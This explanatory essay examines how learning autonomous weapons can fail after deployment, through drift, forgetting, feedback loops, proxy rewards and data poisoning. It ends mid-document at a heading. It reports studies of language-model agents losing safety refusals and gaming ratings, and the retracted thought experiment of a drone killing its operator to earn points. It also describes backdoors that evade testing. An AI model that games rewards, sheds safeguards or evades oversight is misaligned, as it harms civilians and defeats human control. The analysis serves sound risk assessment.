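# Autonomous weapons that learn after deployment: foreseeable failures and continuous testing

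## What is a learning autonomous weapon, and what is in use today?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Drones, missiles and loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area and dive onto a target) can all be autonomous. Many newer ones depend on machine learning. Engineers fit software to a large collection of examples until it can tell a tank from a bus well enough, instead of writing rules for the distinction. In a learning autonomous weapon, this fitting continues after the weapon enters service. New data change the software, so the version in use may differ from the one that engineers tested and lawyers approved.

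The definition of autonomy above follows the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Hua (2020) observes in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that no definition is generally accepted. Hua sorts weapons by the role a human plays. A person may command each use of force, supervise a weapon that acts by itself and override it if necessary, or have no role once the weapon is running. Hua counts the last two kinds as autonomous.

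A weapon can be autonomous without learning. The Israeli Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, selects its own targets using simple, predictable tracking functions. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, use it to show how broad the American definition is; critics think that definition might also cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Other proposed definitions are too narrow. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that this excludes most of the weapons already in use.

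### How engineers train, test and field a model

A drone can use a camera and a model to recognise vehicles. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image and produces a score for each class of object on its list. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells such a module, about the size of a bar of soap. Its list includes infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS. The software can lock on to a target from a kilometre away.

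Training begins with images that people have labelled. The model produces its scores, and a formula called the loss measures how far they fall from the labels. The training software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. The software repeats this step many thousands of times.

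A model needs to be tested on images that were not used to train it. Data scientists commonly split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Because both parts come from the same source, a good score shows only that the model works on similar images. The Avengers team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which began as a group of volunteers in 2022, therefore built a separate validation set, which gives a more accurate count of false alarms. CSIS reports that, for a given Russian tank, the set includes pictures of it in other colours, under camouflage, hidden in bushes and covered with an anti-drone net.

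To deploy the model, engineers copy its parameters onto a chip in the drone. In flight, the chip computes scores from camera images, and other software compares those scores with a threshold the designers set. This computation doesn't change the parameters, so they stay the same unless someone arranges for them to change.

### Frozen models, fleet retraining and on-board learning

A frozen model does not learn after deployment. Its parameters stay the same until the drone crashes or goes out of service. The drone may still fail in new ways because its surroundings can change. If the enemy introduces a vehicle that was missing from the training images, the model will give it the scores of whatever it most resembles. Engineers call such a mismatch between training data and actual conditions a distribution shift, and they call the gradual worsening that often follows drift. Freezing the model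 does help testers, because the model in the field is the same one that passed the test.

In fleet retraining, many drones send their footage to a central point. People label it, engineers retrain the model, and a new version goes out to every drone. The model on each drone doesn't change between releases, and all the drones that have installed the update carry the same version. Before each release, somebody can test the new version and refuse to send it. If nobody catches a fault then, the whole fleet receives it.

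In on-board learning, also called "online" or "in situ" learning, a weapon such as a drone adjusts its own parameters during or between flights, without a new software release. Two initially identical drones will develop different parameters if one flies over forest and the other over a town. After a month, a hundred drones could be running a hundred different models that no one has tested.

The drone would also need a substitute for the people who supply the labels. It might treat its own most confident guesses as correct, take corrections from an operator, or use a reward such as a registered hit. Learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning. Hua points out that it merges a system's training with its use, because the system tries different actions in its working environment and adjusts its parameters based on the results. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that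 mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero had clearer feedback than a drone would, though, because the rules of Go determine who won each game, while a drone that has just struck a vehicle often cannot find out who was inside.

Tracking software commonly stores an image of the object it has locked on to and updates it frame by frame as the drone closes in. This is a borderline case because the software adapts in flight, but only to a single object for a matter of seconds, and the recognition model does not change. It therefore does not count as on-board learning in the sense that matters for testing and review.

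### The law that governs an attack

International humanitarian law governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The rules also bind states that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States, as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. This test is already hard for the vehicle-recognising drone. An army may have commandeered a baker's truck while an identical one delivers bread in the next street, and correctly recognising both as trucks does not establish whether either is a military objective.

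Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attacking a tank parked beside a clinic can therefore be unlawful even though the tank is a lawful target. The drone's scores for "tank" and "truck" don't include an estimate of who is nearby, so a person or other software has to supply one.

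The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

All these duties fall on people and states. A commander who launches an autonomous drone meets them largely in advance, by relying on tests of the drone's behaviour. If the drone has changed since those tests, the results may be out of date. Article 36 of the protocol also requires a weapons review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

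### What fielded systems do

Weapons that select their own targets have been used in war, but well-documented cases are recent. In March 2025, CSIS still found no full autonomy in the war in Ukraine. Software helped weapons navigate and stay locked on a target, while humans decided whether to engage. Reports from 2026 indicate that this has changed.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukraine has recorded these as the first civilian deaths from such a system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted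 object-recognition software in the wreckage. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the debris, so one party to the war supplied much of it. It bears on who selected the target, but the stored recognition model is no sign that the drone could learn, because a drone with a frozen model would be expected to carry one too.

The evidence for other cases is thinner. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes a strike on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 by drones with autonomous guidance, and adds that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets with no operator. For the Ukrainian side, *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a developer's recollection from New Scientist. By this account, about two years earlier, drones near Bakhmut lost their link on entering a set area, then searched it and attacked by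 themselves. Destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers were reportedly found there afterwards. The practice did not spread widely.

The best-known claim is an older one from 2021, when a United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition the panel described as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel's wording left open whether any Kargu-2 had chosen a target alone. The manufacturer, STM, has advertised machine learning on board the munition, but this could equally describe a frozen model, which is also a product of machine learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Kargu among deployed systems, and the public record does not safely support a stronger claim.

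The evidence for retraining is much firmer, and Ukraine has built the largest known system for it. Troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the country's battlefield management software, and specialists at the state defence-technology programme Brave1 verify the results. The defence ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that DELTA supplies most of the roughly five million annotated images at Avengers Labs, the training platform that grew out of the Avengers team's work, and that developers use them to train target recognition. Britain and Denmark have obtained access. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that foreign firms train their models inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the images, and that the ministry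 removes identifying details and holds the data back for a time to protect soldiers still in the field. Models trained there must therefore lag behind conditions at the front by at least that delay.

A private market in such footage is also growing. The American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video from the war (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). Analysts whom Kryzhanivska cites believe that Russia's recent daytime raids, which are less effective than night raids, serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. They infer this from Russia's tactics, and no Russian document supports it so far.

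There is no reliable public figure for how quickly this footage leads to new software for strike drones. CSIS says that Ukrainian firms favour small models on cheap chips partly because they can retrain and replace them fast, but it doesn't say how long this takes. It does give a figure for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming aircraft. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound for training, and then upgrades every station remotely.

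The US Navy has published a similar figure for its underwater drones. Project AMMO keeps target-recognition models current on unmanned vehicles, at first for finding mines. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, showed that they could cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the reduction at 97 per cent, which would leave five or six days. *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs*, from Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors, reports that retraining fell from twelve months to six days, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. The deployment figure matches the Navy's, but the twelve-month figure comes only from the company.

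A $16.5 million award in 2025 paid for more retraining and widened the project beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In May 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract with the same company, with the mined Strait of Hormuz in mind. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* describes minesweepers that "learn" about unfamiliar mines in days. That word can easily mislead, because the process the article describes is fleet retraining, in which software monitors the detection models' performance and human operators identify the failures and push out corrections.

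A turnaround of about a week is well documented only for microphones and mine-hunters, which do not fire at anyone. Strike drones in Ukraine plausibly receive new models at a similar pace, since the labelled data and the remote updates both exist, but this is an inference.

No public evidence confirms on-board learning, in which a weapon in service changes its own target-recognition model while in use. Some descriptions suggest otherwise. CSIS writes that machine learning lets drones "learn from each operation" and improve through reinforcement learning, but it also describes the AI then in use as basic object recognition and tracking. In 2020, Hua treated learning weapons as a future technology, and nothing published since shows one in use.

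Armed forces keep such details secret, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that weapons in use today do not learn on board. There are also practical reasons to believe they don't. Most of the drones in question are cheap and fly one way, so anything a drone learned on its approach would be lost in the explosion unless it had first transmitted it, which would be the first step of fleet retraining. Small chips that can run a model may lack the power to train one. Training also needs correct labels, which Ukraine gets by having people check video, and a drone has no obvious way to get them on board. On-board learning would make more sense in machines that return and are used again, such as reusable aircraft, patrol boats and ground vehicles.

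### Why armed forces want learning after deployment

A model gets worse if nobody updates it, and in war this can happen quickly. Colijn and Podar say that a change of uniform is enough to disrupt the recognition of combatants. The Avengers team ran into this problem in its first year. It had trained models on footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads, which worked while Russian columns were driving past them. When the Russians withdrew from the north, the models lost most of their usefulness. The team had to start again with drone footage, which shows vehicles from above, at varying distances and often very small.

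Differences in terrain also degrade recognition under water. Alex Campbell, the Defense Innovation Unit's lead for the Navy, says in a case study by Latent AI, another of the project's contractors, that the seabed of the Red Sea does not look like the seabed off Hawaii. The Navy has asked industry for adaptive recognition software because existing software, built for uniform seabeds with little marine life, performs poorly in cluttered coastal waters, according to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*.

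The enemy also tries to make the model fail. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery and keep improving their camouflage. CSIS concludes that recognition models need a constant supply of new data to stay accurate. The analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest that the early forms of autonomy now in use adapt poorly when conditions change fast.

It is harder to say how much retraining improves a weapon's effectiveness. CSIS credits autonomous navigation with raising the hit rate of Ukraine's drones from 10–20 per cent of attempts to 70–80 per cent. A drone that can steer itself through the last stretch no longer misses because of jamming or an unskilled pilot. Breaking Defense (2025) drew on the CSIS figure but attributed the gain, which it reported as three- or fourfold, to retraining publicly available models on combat data. Retraining may have contributed,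 but the figure does not measure by how much.

In the United States, adaptation has become an official aim. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November 2026 tells the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to build unmanned forces that "operationalize adaptation". A first working capability is due by 1 October 2027. "Adaptation" here could cover new hardware and tactics as well as new software.

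Fleet retraining meets much of this demand when drones can send data back and receive updates, but jamming often prevents both. Britain has asked firms applying to use Avengers Labs for systems that work fully when communications are degraded or satellite navigation is unavailable. A frozen model can satisfy that request as long as the surroundings stay familiar. When the link is lost and the surroundings are new, a weapon can improve only by learning on board. Hua says that a machine able to learn "on the job" copes far better with uncertain surroundings, but that its behaviour becomes harder to predict beforehand and to explain afterwards.

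## How can a weapon's own learning make it more dangerous?

After deployment, a weapon learns by the same procedure engineers used to train it, but on different data. Engineers chose the original images, and people labeled them. The new images come from wherever the weapon fights, and if the weapon learns on board, it may label them itself. The weapon can therefore become more dangerous even if every step works as designed and no enemy plants misleading data.

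### The update rule

A single update applies the training formula to new data:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; D)

D is the batch of new examples, each an image with a label. As in training, θ is the set of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient (the slopes of the loss) and η is the step size. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves against its slope, so that the loss falls. If a parameter is 0.80, its slope is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the update changes the parameter to 0.80 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.795. All the parameters change at once, and the model then repeats the update on the next batch.

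Nothing in the rule refers to the original training images, the tests the model passed or the law. If the labels in D are wrong, the update pulls the model towards them just as efficiently as it would towards correct ones. If L leaves out something important, such as the distance to the nearest clinic, no slope will reflect it. A large η lets a model adapt within minutes, but it also lets a few bad examples do damage just as quickly.

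### Distribution shift

A mismatch between training data and the battlefield also harms models that do not learn after deployment. Continued learning is meant to correct this, and sometimes does. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* for the US Navy, which hoped to track movements on aircraft carrier decks automatically. Their experiments used handwritten digits instead of ships. A model trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees recognised all of those rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees.

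The team then let a group of such models retrain on incoming images. Retraining kept accuracy up well beyond the original range when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. Recognizing digits is a toy problem, and the 22% is not an estimate for any weapon. The dependence on speed matters more, because armies often change surroundings abruptly. For example, a unit can fly its drones from a forest to a desert overnight.

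Learning can also create a new mismatch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model to one theatre can fit it too closely to that theatre, making it worse in landscapes that its original training covered. A patrol drone that has spent a winter adapting to dark vehicles on snow may identify vehicles on bare soil less accurately than it did when it left the factory. Its commander would still have the factory's test results for bare soil, but those results would be from before the model changed.

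Some mismatches are too specific for testers to find. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which drones kill several civilians because the pattern of their traditional clothing, seen from one particular angle, triggers a false recognition. The testers had included regional dress but not that angle. A frozen model would repeat the mistake whenever the pattern and angle coincided. A learning model might correct it if somebody supplied the right label, but without that label it might learn from the mistake as though it had been a success.

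### Forgetting

An update on new data can undo what a model learned from old data. For a small step, the effect on the old loss is approximately

L_old(θ_new) ≈ L_old(θ_old) − η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The dot means multiplying each parameter's two slopes and adding up the products. A step that improves the model on the new data also improves it on the old data if the sum is positive, but makes it worse on the old data if the sum is negative. Thousands of steps of the second kind can wipe out a skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

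*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a weapon. The researchers took a model that finds drones in heat images, as an air-defence system might, and trained it on three datasets in turn. The first contained mostly medium-sized drones. In the third, 88% of the drones were tiny and none were large. The researchers repeatedly tested the model on the first dataset, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding drones and penalises false alarms. The score was 0.673 after the first stage, 0.640 after the second and 0.068 after the third, a 90% drop from the first stage. Detection of large drones fell almost to zero within one pass through the new images.

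The model gained very little from the updates. Its score on the tiny drones never exceeded 0.083, and it kept losing its ability to find large drones even after that score had stopped rising. The new images contained no large drones, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the ability decayed for lack of examples.

The trained parameters hardly changed direction in the third stage, with a before-and-after similarity of 0.987 on a scale where 1 means no change. They had changed more in the second stage, when the model forgot very little. Kwik considers some worries about changing parameters overstated, because altering individual ones does not fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves. That may be true of individual parameters, but in this experiment a small overall change made the model lose most of a skill, and an inspector who judged the change by its size would have passed the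 model.

Mixing stored examples of the old data into the new training reduces the damage. When Nguyen and colleagues kept 300 images from the first dataset, 75 for each size of drone, the loss was about half as large. Choosing the images at random within each size worked at least as well as a more elaborate method. Each of these results comes from a single run. In the second stage, the researchers instead penalized the model for departing from its earlier version's outputs, but they had no run without protection for comparison.

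Radar recognition shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026) trained a classifier on 54 types of radar signal in ten successive groups, then scored it on all ten with a measure that combines missed signals and false identifications. Plain retraining, with one pass through each group, scored 21%, while a classifier that could also train on the data from all earlier groups scored 68%. The best of the eighteen existing sequential learning methods they compared reached 63%. That method computes the sum of products in the formula above and corrects any step that would raise the loss on stored old signals. Their improved version of it reached 66%.

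In these runs, replaying stored signals closed 77 to 88% of the gap between plain retraining and training on all the data, but the classifier was given the group each signal came from. A receiver in combat would not have that information, and without it replay closed only 46 to 55% of the gap. The signals were synthetic, so the exact scores are weak evidence of performance on radar in the field.

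Some models forget little as they learn new tasks. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained large robot-control models on one simulated task after another. These models move a robot arm based on a camera image and a written instruction. On one set of tasks, the success rate rose by 24 percentage points to 81%, and the average loss on tasks learned earlier was 0.3 points. On another, it rose by 38 points to 93%, with a loss of 1 point. The models also improved slightly on tasks they had not been trained on.

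The researchers trace this to three conditions. The model was large and had already learned from a lot of data, its original parameters stayed frozen while training adjusted a small add-on, and it learned by reinforcement from its own current attempts. Removing any one of these increased forgetting significantly. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports the last condition, as it found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than retraining on labelled examples in language tasks and simulated robot tasks.

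Most strike drones today are closer to the thermal detector than to the robot arm, because they carry small models that engineers train on labelled images. The robot arm also trained with a simulator that could reliably detect whether each attempt had succeeded, and there is no comparable check on a battlefield. A larger military robot with a large pretrained model might well forget less.

Forgetting is easier to prevent in fleet retraining than in a drone that learns on board, because engineers can train each new version on the whole archive. Ukraine's archive holds about five million annotated images, whereas a drone can store a few examples at best. Engineers lose this protection if they rush out an update trained only on last week's footage.

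### Losing restraint

Further learning can also make a model less cautious. Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and that training changes the same parameters that hold the models' other abilities. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined how self-improvement affects refusal in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks.

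In one experiment, language models set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts to solve them. Afterwards, all of them gave unsafe answers to harmful requests more often. In two models tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Models became less safe even when the training data they had generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

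In another experiment, the parameters did not change. A coding agent worked through three rounds of programming problems and wrote down strategies for later use. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious software. With access to its notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat the notes only as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

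These percentages do not carry over to a vehicle recogniser, which has no requests to refuse. The nearest equivalent to refusal is a weapon holding its fire when its scores are middling or people are close by. If a weapon has learned that restraint from examples, further training on successful strikes could weaken it, because strike footage contains few cases where holding fire was right. Designers can avoid this by using a run-time constraint, a separate, fixed mechanism that blocks certain actions whatever the learned model proposes. However, updates to the model can still change the information the constraint relies on. For example, a rule against firing within 200 metres of a civilian gives no protection once the recogniser has stopped recognising civilians.

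The agent with the notes had frozen parameters, yet its behaviour changed because its memory grew. Freezing a weapon's parameters therefore does not fix its behaviour if it consults a growing memory. Public descriptions of today's strike drones mention no such memory, but *SAR-RAG* (2026) proposes something similar for recognising vehicles in radar images. The system compares each new image with a library of known examples, which is meant to grow as new images come in. The design includes a human verifier, and the continual-learning part is so far only notional.

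### Feedback loops

A weapon that labels its own data can learn from its mistakes as if they were successes. In an invented example, a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It detects 90% of the military objects and mistakes 1% of the 900 civilian ones for military, so it engages 90 military objects and 9 civilian ones. It stores all 99 as correct examples of military objects, so about 9% of its new labels are wrong.

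Training on these labels raises the scores given to whatever features the nine civilian objects shared, perhaps a canvas cover. Suppose the false positive rate then rises to 2% while detection stays at 90%. Over the next 1,000 objects, the drone makes 90 right engagements and 18 wrong ones. It records all 108 as successes, but 17% of the labels are now wrong.

In general, if p is the proportion of objects that are military, d the detection rate and f the rate of false positives, then

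share of wrong labels = f(1 − p) / (dp + f(1 − p))

The share of wrong labels depends heavily on p. If the same drone moves to an area where only 10 objects in 1,000 are military and its error rate stays at 1%, it will make on average 9.9 wrong engagements for every 9 right ones, so more than half of its new labels will be wrong.

The arithmetic does not prove that errors must grow. Models tolerate a fair amount of random mislabelling, because random errors pull the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out. But a drone's own false positives cluster around the objects it already mistakes for targets, so they tend to pull the parameters in the same direction.

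Several experiments have tested whether such loops run away in practice, using image recognisers that keep updating in use without correct labels. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) ran them on long streams of photographs in which one artificial disturbance, such as blur, gradually gave way to another. On the hardest streams, a model that was not updated recognised 14.8% of the images. The same model recognised only 1.2% when it trained itself on its own guesses by a standard method, because it had abruptly started to assign nearly everything to a few classes.

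On the easiest streams, the frozen model recognised 54.9%. The standard method again did worse, at 45.1%, but a more careful one reached 60.9%. Regularly resetting the parameters to their original values also helped, raising the standard method's score on the hardest streams to 23.3%, above the frozen model's. Learning from unchecked guesses can therefore be useful as long as something stops the errors from accumulating.

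Chance can also affect whether learning fails. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a standard method collapsed in four of eight runs when it adapted quickly to a stream in which the mix of classes kept changing, and in none of three runs when it adapted more gently. A drone could easily encounter such a stream, for example if it saw a military convoy and then an hour of farm traffic. One successful trial would therefore be weak evidence that the next drone of the same type will be safe.

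The same experiments measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For an unprotected method that collapsed in two of three runs, the gap averaged 73 percentage points. This would matter a great deal in a weapon, because many designs rely on a confidence threshold to prevent doubtful attacks, and a threshold does not help if the model is confident and wrong.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with no collapse in any of three methods over 256 batches of images. The stream included six disturbances, two of which occurred twice. One method scored 76.4% when it met the same noise again, up from 74.4% the first time. However, the images were simpler than those used by Lim and colleagues, with ten classes instead of a thousand. The trial was also much shorter than theirs, which followed some models for up to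 110,000 batches, and a short trial can end before a collapse begins.

None of these experiments involved a weapon. The disturbances were artificial, and the recognisers updated on a constant stream of images, whereas a drone that stored only its engagements would update far less often. The mechanism still carries over, because in both cases the model learns from its own unchecked output as if it were correct. The experiments do not show which classes would take over in a drone, and mistaking everything for tanks would be disastrous, whereas mistaking everything for trees would only make the drone useless.

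People can break the loop by checking the labels, but a drone that learns on board between flights might have nobody to check them. The drone also can't directly measure its accuracy on live data, as Goodman and colleagues point out. Their system relied instead on indirect signs, such as how closely a new image resembled the training images.

Human checks make a runaway loop much less likely in Ukraine's fleet retraining, but some errors may still get through. It is easier to confirm from video that a drone hit a truck than that the truck was military. Strike footage also shows only attacked targets, so it omits the civilian vehicles that drones rightly ignored. Those are the examples a model most needs to learn what not to attack.

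### Proxy goals

A weapon can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate data if its reward is badly chosen. Commanders want a drone to weaken the enemy lawfully, but no sensor measures that, so engineers have to reward a measurable proxy, such as registered hits. A burning delivery van counts as a hit just as a burning supply truck does, so a drone that learns from hits will learn to attack both if both are easy to strike.

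Colijn and Podar give a more striking hypothetical example. A weapon's task is to reduce enemy activity, measured by the sound of gunfire. It begins to attack construction sites and firework displays, because silencing them also reduces the noise. No weapon is known to have done this, and a competent engineer might well foresee this flaw. Experiments with software agents show that subtler flaws are harder to foresee.

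In one test by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent remembered its past conversations and the ratings customers had given it. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had learned, apparently from that one mistake, to associate refunds with good ratings.

The researchers also gave seven leading language models a memory of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models took an action that harmed the user or the company in about 72% of new cases. Without the memory, they never did. One medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good ratings, and it advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these histories themselves to test for the weakness, so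 the 72% measures how easily a misleading record can steer a model, not how often such records arise in normal use.

A weapon rewarded for hits would face a similar problem, with worse feedback. An angry customer can complain, and the company eventually finds out about the refunds. A drone is rewarded for a hit immediately, but people may not learn for weeks that the dead were civilians, if anyone ever does. By then the drone may have learned from many more such hits.

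The best-known story about a proxy goal did not really happen. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each attack and sometimes said no, which kept the drone from earning points. In his story, the drone therefore killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send it orders.

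News media around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tried it. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

As a thought experiment, the story makes a fair point about rewards. If a drone earns points only for destroying sites, an order to hold fire is an obstacle, and penalising one way of removing it leaves the others open. But a drone could discover such a strategy only by trying it in training and earning more points, or by planning ahead with a detailed model of the world that included the operator and the tower. A recogniser that only scores camera images can do neither. The story applies to systems that choose their own course of action over a whole mission, and no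 fielded weapon in the public record learns in that way.

### Does a fixed goal keep learning safe?

McFarland and Assaad, who study the legal review of learning weapons, are less worried. They argue that learning optimises how a weapon pursues its goal but does not change the goal. In their example, a system that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving one, by an amount that depends on the target's distance and speed. The system shoots differently, but its output is still "locate and shoot". They accept that particular behaviours may be unpredictable, but hold that the weapon's fundamental purpose remains known.

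An update changes the weapon's parameters θ but not the loss L that its designers wrote. A weapon that learns to hit vehicles will not take up an unrelated task, and anyone who assesses it knows what behavior its training favors.

A weapon can learn more dangerous methods even if its goal never changes. Suppose that a drone's goal is to destroy military vehicles. The drone may learn to attack sooner and with less certainty, because vehicles escape while it waits. It may also learn to strike vehicles when they stop, which in a town is often next to houses. Both habits would increase its hits but also the danger to civilians. The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to these choices.

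Learning can also change what the goal means in practice. The phrase "military vehicle" in a designer's specification affects the drone only through the parameters that recognise military vehicles. In the feedback-loop example, the drone gradually came to classify civilian trucks with canvas covers as military, even though the goal stayed the same and the specification would still have looked acceptable.

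McFarland and Assaad recognize part of this difficulty. They suggest that designers might bar a locate-and-shoot system from learning to engage targets closer to civilians than its first reviewers had assumed, even if engaging them would let it destroy more targets. This is sensible, but the protection would then come mostly from the added limit rather than the fixed goal.

William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, makes a more useful distinction, based on what the weapon learns. He sees no legal or ethical objection to a weapon learning to detect civilians and civilian objects more reliably, but considers it unacceptable for a weapon to learn to loosen constraints that reflect the law of targeting. For everything in between, he wants tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether all its possible results would comply with the law.

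The distinction is clear in extreme cases, but a single update can fall on both sides of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone observes 900 civilian objects, 50 of which are tractors, and mistakes 1% of each kind for military vehicles. After an update, it mistakes only 0.5% of the other objects but 6% of the tractors. The expected number of errors drops from 9 to about 7, so the drone recognises civilian objects better on average, but a farmer on a tractor is now six times as likely to be attacked.

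## How can enemies and other machines change what it learns?

A learning weapon gets its data from the battlefield, where the enemy controls much of what the weapon can observe, including how enemy trucks look, where they park and what stands beside them. If the weapon works in a group, other machines also supply some of its data. Either source can lead it to learn something harmful, even if its own software works correctly.

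### Deceiving a model and corrupting its data

An enemy can cause a model to misidentify a target by changing how the target looks on camera. For example, a drone may give a tank under unfamiliar netting a low score for "tank" and fly past it. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term "evasion" for altering an input to an already trained model to change its output. Evasion doesn't change the model's parameters, so the drone will recognise the tank again once the netting comes off.

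Data poisoning corrupts a model's training. The attacker inserts or alters some of the examples, and the update rule builds the resulting error into the parameters. The error stays there after the attacker has left, and it can affect how the model handles images that the attacker never touched. If engineers train a model once, in a secure building, an attacker can interfere only during that period, but a weapon that learns after deployment gives the enemy a new opportunity with every update.

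Stored examples can prolong the damage. Replaying old examples helps a model remember earlier skills, but it also repeats any errors in them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a paper on software that detects computer break-ins, points out that such a model reuses its stored examples at every later update. The model therefore relearns a single false label each time, and the harm compounds.

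Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which an ordinary test would reveal. Other attacks change only the response to a few chosen objects, or to a hidden pattern known as a backdoor, and an ordinary test can miss them. Suppose 5 of 10,000 test images contain the pattern. Even if the model gets all 5 wrong, its score falls by only 0.05 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for the normal difference between two versions. If none of the images contains the pattern, the score does not fall at all.

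Human checks make poisoning harder, but a person who confirms that each label is right would miss an attack that uses correctly labelled images. According to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad, which makes them unsuitable for systems that keep learning. If a drone updates itself on one night's images and the enemy staged most of what it saw, an automatic check may have no clean majority to compare the staged images with. NIST says that no defence for the widely used learning algorithms comes with a mathematical proof of security. Engineers adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new form of attack may defeat them.

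### Why the attacker has the advantage

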